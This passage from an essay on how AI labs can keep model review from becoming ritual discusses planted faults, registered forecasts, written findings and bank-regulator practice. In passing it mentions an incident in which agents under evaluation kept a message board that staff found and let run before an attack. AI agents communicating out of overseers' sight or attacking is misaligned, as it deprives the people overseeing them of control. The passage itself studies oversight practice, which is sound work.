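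The objection is strongest against the safeguards that transfer easily, because a lab can produce an inventory, a findings list and an audit report without anyone thinking hard. It is weaker against planted faults and registered predictions, because a reviewer can't catch a hidden error by filling in a form, and a forecast of 95% is still far off when the result is 79%, however good the paperwork is. A lab that can run only part of the process should therefore keep these two and cut the written reports.

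Not keeping records also has drawbacks. In late June, OpenAI staff found the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. A written finding at that point, more than a week before the attack, would have required a named person to fix the problem or explain why not. That person might still have given a poor explanation, as managers did at JPMorgan, but the company's board could have seen who gave it and when.

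A lab can check whether its review process has become a ritual by tracking whether reviews lead to changes over time, as bank regulators suggested in 2011. If 100 reviews in a row lead to no change, the models may be sound or the reviewers may have stopped trying. Planting faults for reviewers to find can help the lab tell which is true. If reviewers catch most of the planted faults but still request no changes to the real models, they have probably found little wrong, at least of the kinds the lab knows how to plant. If they miss most of the planted faults, the 100 clean reviews are very weak evidence that the models are sound.
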